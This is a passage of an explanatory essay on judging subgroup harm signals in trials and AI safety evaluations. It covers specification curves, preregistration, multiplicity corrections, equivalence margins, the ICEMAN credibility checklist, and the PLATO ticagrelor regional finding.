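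The 1,728 analyses all use the same storms, so no simple formula gives the chance of 37 or more significant results. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate it by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between name and deaths, and rerunning all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this process many times shows how many significant results to expect from chance alone.

To apply the method to a harm signal, a reviewer might list three age cut-offs, two definitions of injury, two follow-up periods, two ways of handling dropouts, and the choice of whether to adjust for earlier illness, which gives 48 analyses. Suppose 30 of them show significant harm. The reviewer then shuffles the records of who received the product 1,000 times, and 12 of the shuffled datasets have 30 or more analyses that show significant harm. The p-value for the whole curve is about 0.012.

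The shuffling matters because the 30 results are not independent, since nearly all of them count the same injured people. In CHARISMA's asymptomatic subgroup, for example, the 28 extra cardiovascular deaths would still appear under most choices of control variables, whether or not the drug caused them. If the reviewer picked the subgroup because it looked worst, the calculation also has to pick whichever subgroup looks worst in each shuffled dataset. Otherwise 0.012 is wrong for the reason Gelman and Loken give.

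Counting significant results can also hide a real harm, because small slices have little power and most results on the curve may be non-significant. A reviewer can learn more from the size and direction of the estimates. If 46 of the 48 point towards harm and most are of similar size, the finding doesn't depend on one odd analysis choice, though it could still be due to chance.

A specification curve depends on which analyses are included. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when the choice between options is arbitrary and when one option is better justified than the rest. If an injury takes a month to develop, an analysis of the first week is worse than an analysis of the first three months. Including both, and combining each with every other choice, fills half of the curve with analyses that could not find the harm. Simonsohn and colleagues accept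 that competent researchers will list different analyses. They claim only that the curve shows whether two people disagree about which analyses are valid or have merely reported different ones.

### Making a harm disappear

People usually discuss forking paths as a source of false discoveries, because academic researchers want to find something. The author of a safety report may want to find nothing, and the same freedom helps. Suppose a trial has 800 people in each arm, and a product causes injuries in one slice of 200 per arm but nowhere else:

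| Analysis | Injured, product | Injured, control | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice by itself | 36 of 200 (18%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.02 |
| Merged with the other 600 per arm | 96 of 800 (12%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.20 |
| The slice, severe injuries only | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0.28 |
| The slice, with a Bonferroni correction for ten slices | 36 of 200 (18%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.20 |

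The choices in the last three rows are all defensible, because small slices are noisy, severe injuries matter most, and ten slices call for some correction. (The dispute over OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats was partly about such a correction.) In the third row, the product still multiplies the risk by 1.8, but too few injuries are left to prove it.

An author can do this unintentionally. Somebody who believes the product is safe will find 36 injuries in the product arm surprising and check the records, but will see no reason to check the 20 in the control arm. If they reclassify six of the 36 as unrelated to the product, the comparison becomes 30 against 20 and the p-value rises to 0.13. All six may have been unrelated, but a similar check of the control arm might have removed some of the 20 too.

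After the hurricane study appeared, the journal published four critiques, each with a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues calculate that it could have published nearly 1,700 such critiques. The critics were probably right, given how few analyses supported the finding. But a company that wanted to dismiss a real harm in a small subgroup could have just as many analyses to choose from. Silberzahn and colleagues add that commentators have an incentive to reach a different conclusion from the original, since editors rarely publish a re-analysis that agrees.

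A reviewer can look for different signs in each direction:

| Choice | May have created a harm | May have hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Slice boundaries | An odd cut-off, such as age 63, that similar reports don't use | Slices much broader than the categories in the original data |
| Outcome | A combination of events that the plan doesn't mention | Severe events only, with no count of the others |
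| Follow-up | A period that ends just after a cluster of injuries | A period too short for the injury to develop |
| Exclusions | A rule that removes mostly healthy people from the product arm | Injuries reclassified in one arm only |
| Correction | None, although the analyst looked at many slices | A long list of trivial outcomes, or a correction for harms but not for benefits |

None of these proves that anyone chose an analysis for its result. In both cases, the most useful things to request are the dated analysis plan and the number of people and events in each arm, broken down into the narrowest categories available. With those counts, a reviewer can move a boundary by a few years, or undo a merger, and see whether the harm signal changes.

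### What a plan can and cannot fix

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. It fixes the analysis choices, φ, so the researchers would have run the same test on any data, and its p-value is valid. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and statistically significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perception task. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and analysed it according to a plan fixed in advance. Based on the first result, they had a better than 99% chance of finding the effect again, but the new p-value was 0.59.

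Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration would not have made the 29 football teams agree, because each team could have registered its own plan and still reached a different answer. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest registering a whole specification curve instead of one analysis. Preregistration also does little to fix a bad plan. A company can decide in advance to merge all the small slices and count only severe injuries. Its p-values will then be correct, but its trial will have little chance of detecting the harm in the table above.

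A more basic objection is that nobody can plan an analysis of a harm they haven't thought of. Gelman and Loken say the most important hypotheses in their own research "could never have been formulated ahead of time". Safety reviewers have even more reason to raise this objection, because planners list the injuries they expect and the unexpected ones may be worse.

The objection applies to a rule that only planned analyses count, but not to preregistration itself, which lets researchers look at anything as long as they label what they find as exploratory. They can then preregister a second study to test for any surprising harm. A plan can also cover the search for harms without naming them. For example, researchers can promise to publish the counts of every type of injury in every subgroup, and say beforehand how large an excess will lead to a follow-up study.

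The second study may be slow or impossible for a drug, but it is often cheap for an AI system. Even so, AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argued for it in *Reproducibility*. They want reviewers and policymakers to be able to tell a prediction from an explanation made up after seeing the results. They concede that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

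### Recording pilots and prompt changes

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for preregistering studies that use AI models in place of human participants. Vaccaro's main reason is that the expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment anyone tries, whereas another run with an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Some economists, including Horton and colleagues, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it easy to try many versions without reporting them all.

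To show how much these choices can matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a neutral estimate, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the test. Some showed anchoring in reverse, some showed none, and some showed more than people typically do. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report "consistent" anchoring across them.

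Only part of this spread comes from arbitrary choices. The outlier rule is an analysis choice, but the nine models are different systems and may really differ in how they respond to anchors. For a safety evaluation, a harm that appears in one model but not another could be the most important result.

Researchers who use the template record the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another model scores the answers, they record its version and instructions too. They can plan changes in stages if they write the rules first. For example, they might commit to giving the model more context if its accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%. They also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

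The most unusual part is the pilot history, in which researchers state how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, since developing a prompt is a normal part of the work. But readers should know about it, because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

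Fresh data would not solve this. If the researcher registers that prompt and runs it a thousand more times, the results will reliably show how the model responds to that prompt, but not to the other fourteen. The same applies to a safety evaluation that reports no harm. A developer who tried fifteen prompts and registered the one on which the model behaved best could pass a strictly planned test, and a reviewer who saw only the final plan could not tell that the other fourteen had been tried.

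The history depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie, and that some may try many versions and register only the one that worked. She relies on the record to make lying riskier, especially if researchers also share the raw outputs and code. A reviewer could also ask for the developer's usage logs, which show the time and prompt of each run.

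## Whether harm deserves a lower standard of proof

Multiplicity corrections, analysis plans and specification curves all make it harder to report a harm that doesn't exist. Many regulators and statisticians, however, consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They argue that correcting for many tests makes a miss more likely, so reviewers should correct harm signals lightly or not at all.

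### The case for leniency

Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error and a false negative a Type II error. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, describes corrections for multiplicity as appropriate in safety data but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern".

European regulators went further in the EMEA (now EMA) guidance *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), writing that correcting for multiple tests is "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when many tests are run to flag possible risks. They also saw little use for p-values in judging side effects, because a large difference in the rate of a serious event is worrying whatever its p-value. Benda's *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (2017) presented a draft revision of the guidance that still called it counterproductive to correct tests used to flag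 risks.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the argument to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. They consider it worse to overlook a model that helps a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold than to raise a false alarm. (OpenAI has voiced a similar worry about false negatives.) They ask researchers to use lenient corrections and to report raw and corrected p-values together, with full effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also want studies large enough for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement at a harmful task.

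Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as inverting the usual priorities of behavioural science, but at a 5% threshold their design only makes misses and false alarms equally likely. A conventional study with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a ratio of four to one. With 95% power, both chances are 5%.

Fleming (2013), in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*, accepts only part of the case for a lower standard of proof. He insists that failing to find a significant harm does not show that a product is safe. But he sets the same requirements for a harm found by exploration as for a benefit found that way, including independent evidence, and warns that the harm's size is probably overestimated.

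Everyone in this debate accepts that correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. The premise that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm is weaker, because none of these authors estimates how much worse it is, and the case for a lower standard of proof depends on that estimate.

### How likely a flagged slice is to be real

Suppose 1 slice in 50 is truly harmful, a test has 30% power to detect the harm, and the threshold is 5%. A reviewer who tests 1,000 slices will on average see this:

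| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

Only 6 of the 55 flagged slices are harmful, or about 11%. If b is the share of slices that are truly harmful, the general formula is:

probability that a flag is real = b × power / (b × power + (1 − b) × threshold)

If acting on a flag fully prevents the harm, acting on all 55 flags would avoid six misses but produce 49 false alarms. That is better than ignoring them all if a miss is more than 49/6, or about eight, times as bad as a false alarm.

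The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Share truly harmful | Threshold | Power | Chance that a flag is real | Acting pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 30% | 11% | 8 false alarms |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 30% | 40% | 1.5 false alarms |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 83 false alarms |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 80% | 25% | 3 false alarms |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 61% | 6% | 16 false alarms |
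| 1 in 50 | 1% | 11% | 19% | 4 false alarms |
| 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 33% | 2 false alarms |

The harm and the slice are the same size in the last three rows as in the first, so power falls as the threshold gets stricter. A flag at a threshold of 0.1% is three times as believable as one at 5%, but the test misses almost 98% of the harmful slices. A reviewer can reduce misses without adding false alarms only by collecting more data, as in the fourth row.

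These figures assume a one-sided test. If the 5% false-positive rate is split between harm and benefit and power stays at 30%, the chance that a flag for harm is real rises to about 20%.

The 11% is also an average over every slice with a p-value below 0.05. Under the same assumptions, a slice with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has about a 6% chance of being harmful, and one with a p-value of exactly 0.001 has about a 26% chance. So a reviewer who reports only that a result was "significant" leaves out useful information.

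The number of slices tested does not appear in the formula, so a flag from a table of 50 slices is as believable as one from a table of 5,000, provided the same share of each table is truly harmful. Similarly, Parker and Weir (2022) point out in *Multiple secondary outcome analyses* that the false-positive rate of each comparison of a trial's secondary outcomes stays the same however many others the researchers run. They therefore think nobody should dismiss a strong effect purely because of multiplicity. In practice, though, longer tables tend to contain less plausible slices. An analyst who has tested age, sex and kidney function may then test month of birth, which lowers the share of truly harmful slices.

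That share is hard to know beforehand, but a reviewer can estimate it roughly from the number of flags. In the verubecestat trials, only about five of the 31 raised side effects among all patients could be due to chance, which suggests that roughly five in six were real. All the interactions between subgroups could be due to chance. An uncorrected p-value of 0.04 would therefore deserve much more attention for a side effect among all patients than for an interaction.

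### What a false alarm costs

Munsaka warns that over-interpreting subgroup findings, or failing to acknowledge them properly, can lead to misguided research or worse care for patients. He gives no figures, but a false alarm about a drug that saves lives may cause deaths. In the heart-failure trial MERIT-HF, metoprolol appeared to save lives everywhere but in the United States. If the American result was a fluke, withholding metoprolol from Americans would have led to many deaths that the drug could have prevented. A miss would then do about as much harm as a false alarm, and the ratio between them would be far below the eight in the example.

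The damage done by missing a real harm varies just as much, and relative risks are a poor guide to it. Fleming compares several known harms by the number of extra events they cause. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, multiplies the risk of a dangerous brain infection about a thousandfold, but the infection is so rare without the drug that this adds only one case for every 1,000 people treated for a year. Cox-2 inhibitors, a family of painkillers, multiply the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by only 1.5, but these events are common, so the drugs cause five extra events per 1,000.

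False alarms also take up time that reviewers could spend finding real harms. In the example, loosening the threshold from 5% to 20% raises the number of harmful slices flagged per 1,000 slices from 6 to 12, but it also raises the total number of flags from 55 to 208. A reviewer with time to investigate only 55 of the 208, chosen at random, would find about three real harms instead of six. Investigating the smallest p-values first would avoid this loss, but the reviewer would then investigate the same 55 slices as under the 5% threshold, so the looser threshold helps only if someone has time to investigate more of the flags.

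False warnings can lead readers to miss true ones. If 49 of every 55 warnings on drug labels were false, a doctor who knew this would have good reason to stop reading them, and would then miss the six that were true.

### Belief and action

The consequences of a wrong decision determine what a reviewer should do about a flag, but they don't change the chance that the flag is real. With the inputs above, that chance is 11% whether the suspected harm is a rash or a death. A reviewer may reasonably ignore the rash flag and investigate the death flag, but should not describe the death flag as better established because the harm is more serious.

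The argument for leniency goes wrong when someone uses the danger of missing a real harm to justify writing that a product "increases" deaths in a subgroup. ICH E9 avoids this mistake by separating reporting from judgement. Investigators should report every indication of toxicity they find when exploring the data, but anyone evaluating whether the effects are real should account for the number of comparisons. ICH E9 also says regulators are unlikely to accept a safety conclusion based only on exploratory subgroups. EMEA similarly acknowledged that the false positive rate is uncontrolled without correction for multiple comparisons, so the plausibility of a flag has to be judged from what is already known about the drug.

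Vaccaro and colleagues ask for raw and corrected p-values to be printed side by side, which fits this division well. Correction leads to a missed harm only if someone stops examining the subgroups that fail it. Readers lose no information if they can see both p-values and how many tests the analyst ran.

One objection is that people can't be trusted to weigh missed harms against false alarms case by case. A regulator might play down a harm when the company is powerful, and a company will always consider false alarms serious. A fixed significance threshold is crude, but nobody can change it after seeing whose product is affected. This is a good reason to decide in advance how serious each kind of error would be and how to respond to a signal. It is a weaker reason for using 0.05, because that means applying the same threshold to a rash and a death.

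Regulators have not settled whether harm deserves a lower standard of proof. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* compares ICH E9, the European document and a third set of international recommendations on safety data, and describes a lack of consensus.

### A ladder of responses

Reviewers can act on a flag in several ways. Fries, Li and Sanchez-Kam (2017), in slides for a working group of the American Statistical Association, list actions that range from closer monitoring, through changing the dose or the choice of patients, to halting a trial, and ask what level of evidence each one needs.

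We can answer this using the calculation above, with the loss from not acting on a real harm set at 100 units. The figures in the second and third columns below are invented, and a reviewer would replace them with estimates for the product under review. Each response includes those listed above it, except that withdrawal replaces restriction.

| Response | Cost if the harm is not real | Damage prevented if it is real | Chance of real harm needed to go this far |
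|---|---|---|---|
| Record the finding and publish the counts | about 0 | about 0 | any |
| Retest on new data | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Monitor users closely meanwhile | 4 | 60 | 9% |
| Restrict use in the slice for a time | 14 | 80 | 33% |
| Withdraw the product | 54 | 95 | 73% |

The last column compares each response with the one above it. Compared with monitoring, restriction adds 10 units of loss if the harm is not real and prevents 20 more units of damage if it is. Restriction is therefore better than monitoring once the odds of a real harm exceed 10 to 20, a probability of 33%.

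An 11% chance that the harm in the flagged slice is real justifies a retest and closer monitoring. Suppose the retest has 80% power and a 5% threshold. If it also shows harm, the odds rise sixteenfold, from 6:49 to about 2:1, and the probability becomes 66%, which is enough to restrict use but not to withdraw the product. If the retest shows no harm, the probability falls to about 2.5%, and the reviewer can stop monitoring and leave the finding on record.

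The sound part of the argument for leniency is that a more serious harm can justify action on the same evidence. If the harm were ten times as serious and the downsides of each response stayed the same, a probability of only about 5% that the harm is real would justify restriction, and about 21% would justify withdrawal. The original flag would then be enough for a temporary restriction before any retest.

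Restriction comes before withdrawal partly because it is easier to undo. Once a product is withdrawn, nobody collects the data that might show it is safe. The harm may also be irreversible, which makes waiting for a retest riskier. If an AI model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can lift a restriction by changing a setting. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can no longer withdraw the model.

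Drug regulators have responded to a single concern with several of these steps. According to Fleming, randomised trials with at least 50,000 patients suggested that Cox-2 inhibitors as a class raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Two of the drugs, rofecoxib and valdecoxib, left the market. Celecoxib stayed on sale on condition that a large safety trial follow promptly. Natalizumab left the market for a time. Its infection risk was never in much doubt, because three cases among several thousand patients were far too many to be due to chance.

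### Why "not significant" does not mean safe

Deciding that a flag is probably false does not show that the slice is safe. Fleming illustrates this with SEAS, a trial of a cholesterol pill combining ezetimibe and simvastatin. The trial tested whether the pill slows the narrowing of a heart valve, but exploratory analysis found 101 new cancers among 944 patients on the pill and 65 among 929 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.55 for new cancers and 1.78 for cancer deaths.

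Two other trials of the pill were under way, with about 20,700 patients in total. Their data gave a relative risk of 0.96 for new cancers, and that part of the signal disappeared. The relative risk of cancer death was 1.34, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.84. Peto and colleagues concluded that the three trials contained no credible evidence that ezetimibe affects cancer rates. Fleming replied that the interval still included an 84% increase in cancer deaths and called for further study. The two conclusions are compatible because Peto and colleagues asked whether the data showed a harm, while Fleming asked whether the data ruled one out.

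An ordinary significance test assumes that the product is harmless unless the data show otherwise, so a harmful product is more likely to pass in a small study. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable harm, and the test assumes that the true harm is at least that large. The product passes only if the data contradict this assumption.

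Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test called two one-sided tests for any uplift study that finds no significant effect. One test checks whether the effect is smaller than an upper limit, the other whether it is larger than a lower limit, and the researcher claims equivalence only if both succeed. A safety reviewer often needs only the upper limit, because it isn't a problem if a product is safer than expected. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. A reviewer can do it by eye, by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies below the upper limit.

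If a subgroup has 200 people in each arm and 10% are injured in both, the estimated difference is zero. But the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval reaches almost 6 extra injuries per 100 people. If the largest acceptable increase is 5 per 100, the subgroup fails. A harmless product would need about 760 people per arm to have a 90% chance of passing.

The margin should depend on what the product is good for. Celecoxib relieves pain and causes fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. The designers of PRECISION, its safety trial, judged that more than three or four extra heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients a year would be unacceptable. The usual rate in such patients was about ten, so they set out to rule out a relative risk of 1.333. With equal arms, the number of events needed for 90% power is approximately:

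events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

This requires 508 events for each comparison of celecoxib with another painkiller, or about 20,000 patients followed for two and a half years. Halving the logarithm of the margin would quadruple the number of events required.

A margin can also lead to two findings that seem contradictory. If a larger trial recorded 1,000 events and estimated a relative risk of 1.15, the interval would run from about 1.02 to 1.30. Celecoxib would then be significantly worse than the other drug, but its excess risk would be within the limit the designers chose, and doctors would need to know both facts.

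Even a large trial can pass an equivalence test when the product is harmful. If patients stop taking the drug, switch to the other arm or drop out, the arms tend to look more alike, which makes harm harder to detect. Fleming therefore wants standards for trial conduct to be set beforehand. For example, he suggests a target of no more than 2% of patients having outcomes missing for reasons that could bias the result, with an absolute limit of 10%.

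### The margins for diabetes drugs

In 2007 a combined analysis of trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, caused heart attacks, with a relative risk of 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). This led the FDA to ask for cardiovascular safety trials of new diabetes drugs (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). Companies had been winning approval for these drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, usually in trials too small and short to reveal an effect on the heart.

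The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two margins for the relative risk of major cardiovascular events:

| Upper end of the 95% interval | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Collect more data before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Generally run a further trial after approval |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval stayed below 1.8, because that result would be significant evidence of harm.

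Fleming calculates that the first stage, ruling out a relative risk of 1.8, requires 122 events, and that a drug passes if its estimated relative risk is below about 1.26. A drug with no effect on the heart would pass 90% of the time, and one that multiplied the risk by 1.5 would pass 17% of the time. A drug that multiplied the risk by 1.3 would still pass 44% of the time, which is why the FDA wanted a second stage. Ruling out 1.3 in that stage requires 611 events, or about 6,000 patients followed for five years. The rule let patients have a probably safe drug early while the company continued to collect evidence.

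For the main outcome in CHARISMA's asymptomatic patients, the upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.59. Under the diabetes standard, that non-significant result would have required another trial. Smaller subgroups can rarely meet such a standard. In a subgroup with 12 events, the estimated relative risk would have to be below about 0.58 to rule out a true value of 1.8, and a harmless product would produce an estimate that low only about 17% of the time. With so few events, a reviewer usually can't establish either harm or safety.

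By 2018 the FDA had doubts about its margins and consulted an advisory committee. Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts* reports that the panel split evenly on the critical question. The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance. None of the trials completed by then had found a higher risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood vessels), and some had found a lower risk. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) describes substantial and consistent reductions in heart and kidney disease with two newer drug classes, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists.

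The trials required by the 2008 rule were expensive and did not find the feared increase, although companies may have abandoned riskier drugs before testing them. But they did find benefits that the older, smaller studies would probably have missed. A retest can change a reviewer's opinion in either direction. If the FDA had responded to rosiglitazone by refusing all new diabetes drugs, nobody would have learned that some of them protect the heart.

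The 2020 draft replaces the universal margins with minimum requirements for patient exposure, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, 500 patients with chronic kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65. The advisers had wanted later trials to depend on the signals found during development, rather than on one rule for every drug. If there is a specific concern before approval, the FDA may still ask a company to collect enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

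## What makes a subgroup harm credible

In the earlier example, a flagged slice had an 11% chance of being truly harmful. That figure is an average over 55 flagged slices, so a reviewer judging one of them needs a reason to place it above or below the average. Methodologists have offered criteria for doing this since the early 1990s. Thirty groups had published their own lists by 2020, each with three to 21 criteria, and none had tested its list on users before publishing it.

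### Building ICEMAN

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, tried to replace these lists with one checklist, ICEMAN. "Effect modification" is another name for an interaction. They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications. A panel of 15 methodologists dropped eight, made eight optional, and condensed the rest into five questions for single trials and eight for meta-analyses. Seventeen trial investigators, review authors and journal editors then tested drafts of the checklist on published claims.

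Users of the manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020) begin by naming one outcome, one measure of effect and one trait that divides the patients. Patients must have had the trait before randomisation. The manual shows why with a trial of strict blood-sugar control in intensive care. The treatment appeared to kill patients who stayed less than three days and save those who stayed longer. But it also shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were different kinds of patients.

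The checklist is for judging a difference between slices, not the harm within one slice. If the difference isn't credible, the manual recommends using the overall result for everyone.

### The five questions for a single trial

Each question has four possible answers:

| Question | Strongly against | Against, or unclear | For | Strongly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did investigators predict the direction of the difference? | Clearly post hoc, or they predicted the opposite | Vague prediction, or no direction | Clear prediction, but no protocol to prove it | Direction stated in an earlier protocol |
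| Does earlier evidence agree? | It points the other way | None, or very weak | Indirect or non-significant support | Significant result in a related trial |
| What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | 0.05 or less, but above 0.01; or no test | 0.01 or less, but above 0.005 | 0.005 or less |
| How many traits did they test? | More than about 10, or openly exploratory, with no correction | 4 to 10, or not stated | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or a correction for the number |
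| If the trait is a number, such as age, where is the cut-off? | Wherever the difference looked largest | Somewhere unexplained | Where the plan put it | No cut-off, full range used |

A subgroup difference is more credible if its direction was predicted in advance. If two subgroups don't really differ, a prediction about which will do worse is right half the time, so a correct prediction can at most double the odds that the difference is real. The rest of its value comes from the reason behind it, since people who predict a direction usually know something about the disease. The manual gives the example of the first large trial of aspirin for people with warning signs of a stroke. Aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women, which nobody had predicted. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to reproduce the difference.

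A subgroup finding is more credible when earlier trials found the same pattern, because chance findings rarely repeat. In one trial, a low-carbohydrate diet worked better than a low-fat diet for people who secrete a lot of insulin and worse for people who secrete little, with an interaction p-value of 0.01. An earlier trial had found the same pattern with a p-value of 0.02. In contrast, a trial of the breast-cancer drug neratinib suggested more benefit in tumours that respond to hormones, but three related trials had suggested the opposite.

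The interaction p-value is the only item on the checklist that directly measures chance. The panel argued about its thresholds more than anything else, and Schandelmaier and colleagues call all the checklist's thresholds arbitrary. They deliberately gave the p-value no more weight than the other answers, so a claim with a borderline p-value can still be reasonably credible, while a tiny p-value may not be enough without support from the other answers.

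The number of traits tested is a less direct clue. It matters mainly because long lists tend to include traits that nobody had much reason to suspect. In a trial of neck artery surgery, investigators tested more than 20 traits and found that patients on low-dose aspirin had a higher operative risk. Surgeons who acted on this would have raised the dose, but a later trial that randomised the dose found that low doses were better.

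Cut-offs matter because an analyst can choose one that makes a subgroup difference look larger. Investigators studying everolimus in breast cancer searched for the cut-off on a genetic score that gave the largest difference between patients above and below it. They reported hazard ratios of 0.39 and 0.62 for the two groups, but even after that search the interaction was not significant (p = 0.17).

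Users may also add other considerations, such as whether the effect changes steadily across three or more ordered groups or whether related outcomes show the same pattern.

### From answers to a rating

The final rating is a mark on a continuous line, divided into four areas that correspond roughly to the chance that the difference is real:

| Rating | Chance that the difference is real | Usual route to this rating |
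|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 25% | Every answer is against or unclear |
| Low | 25% to 50% | At best this, if two answers are strongly against |
| Moderate | 50% to 75% | At best this, if one answer is strongly against or two are against |
| High | Above 75% | No answer is against |

These are suggestions, and users can depart from them if they explain why. The percentages are guesses. Schandelmaier and colleagues say they don't know how valid the ratings are, because checking them would require many attempts to replicate subgroup findings, and researchers rarely try.

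The manual's worked example includes a harm. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot, in injured people who were bleeding. Compared with patients on placebo, those treated within an hour of injury died of bleeding 0.68 times as often, those treated between one and three hours after injury 0.79 times as often, and those treated later 1.44 times as often. The investigators had predicted that the benefit would shrink with delay, but the harm surprised them. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001. Schandelmaier and colleagues rated the difference moderately credible, even though it lacked earlier evidence and the investigators had called their analysis exploratory.

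An unexpected harm in a subgroup can score fairly well on credibility if someone predicted that the subgroup would do worse than the others, even if they expected a smaller benefit rather than harm.

### PLATO: worse in North America

The PLATO trial compared two drugs that stop platelets from forming clots, ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients hospitalized with a heart attack or unstable angina. *Ticagrelor versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2009) reported that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack, a stroke or a vascular death within a year, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel. Death from any cause was also less common on ticagrelor (4.5% versus 5.9%).

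The result looked different in North America (interaction p = 0.045), mostly because of the United States. Krumholz (2012), in *An Inconvenient Finding*, reports that among 1,413 American patients, 11.9% had one of these events on ticagrelor and 9.5% on clopidogrel. The risk was 27% higher on ticagrelor in the United States and 19% lower elsewhere. If the American arms were equal in size, these rates correspond to about 84 events on ticagrelor and 67 on clopidogrel, with a 95% interval for the relative risk of roughly 0.92 to 1.75. The comparison was with another active drug, so even a real difference would mean only that Americans do better on clopidogrel than on ticagrelor.

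The ratings below for CRASH-2 are the manual's own. Those for PLATO come from applying the same rules to the North American result.

| Question | CRASH-2, late treatment | PLATO, North America |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | For | Against: region was in the plan, but with no predicted direction |
| Earlier evidence? | Against or unclear | Against or unclear: none |
| Interaction p-value | Strongly for: below 0.0001 | Against: 0.045 |
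| Number of traits | Strongly against | Strongly against: 33 subgroups, no correction |
| Cut-offs | Strongly for: confirmed over the full range | Does not apply |
| Overall | Moderate | Very low |

The investigators chose 25 of the 33 subgroups beforehand and added eight later. Three interactions were significant, those for region, body weight and use of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Chance alone would produce 1.65 significant interactions on average, and three or more about 23% of the time if the tests were independent.

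Mahaffey (2011), in *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*, similarly calculated a 32% chance that at least one of the plan's four world regions would numerically favour clopidogrel. According to Krumholz, the investigators put the chance of such a reversal in the United States alone at 1 in 10. Both figures include even slight reversals, so they understate how unusual a 27% increase was.

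Comparing the United States with the rest of the world, rather than North America with the rest, lowers the p-value from 0.045 to about 0.01, which changes one answer in the table from "against" to "for". But the investigators chose the new boundary after seeing where the bad results were, so the answer about prediction changes to "strongly against". With two answers strongly against it, the American finding would still have low credibility at best.

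### How the aspirin explanation arrived

In 2009 Wallentin and colleagues reported no apparent explanation for the regional difference. By January 2011 AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, had attributed the difference to aspirin. American doctors prescribe more aspirin, and the company told the FDA that high doses probably made ticagrelor work less well (Drug Industry Daily, *AstraZeneca Says Aspirin Behind Difference in Brilinta Treatment Effect*, 2011).

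Two statistical groups searched 37 characteristics of the patients and their treatment in PLATO, and only aspirin dose explained much of the difference in ticagrelor results between the United States and other countries. NEJM's *Asprin Dosage in U.S. May Explain Disparity in Ticagrelor Results in PLATO* (2011) names the Duke Clinical Research Institute and AstraZeneca as the analysts. In the United States, 53.6% of patients took at least 300 mg of aspirin a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere.

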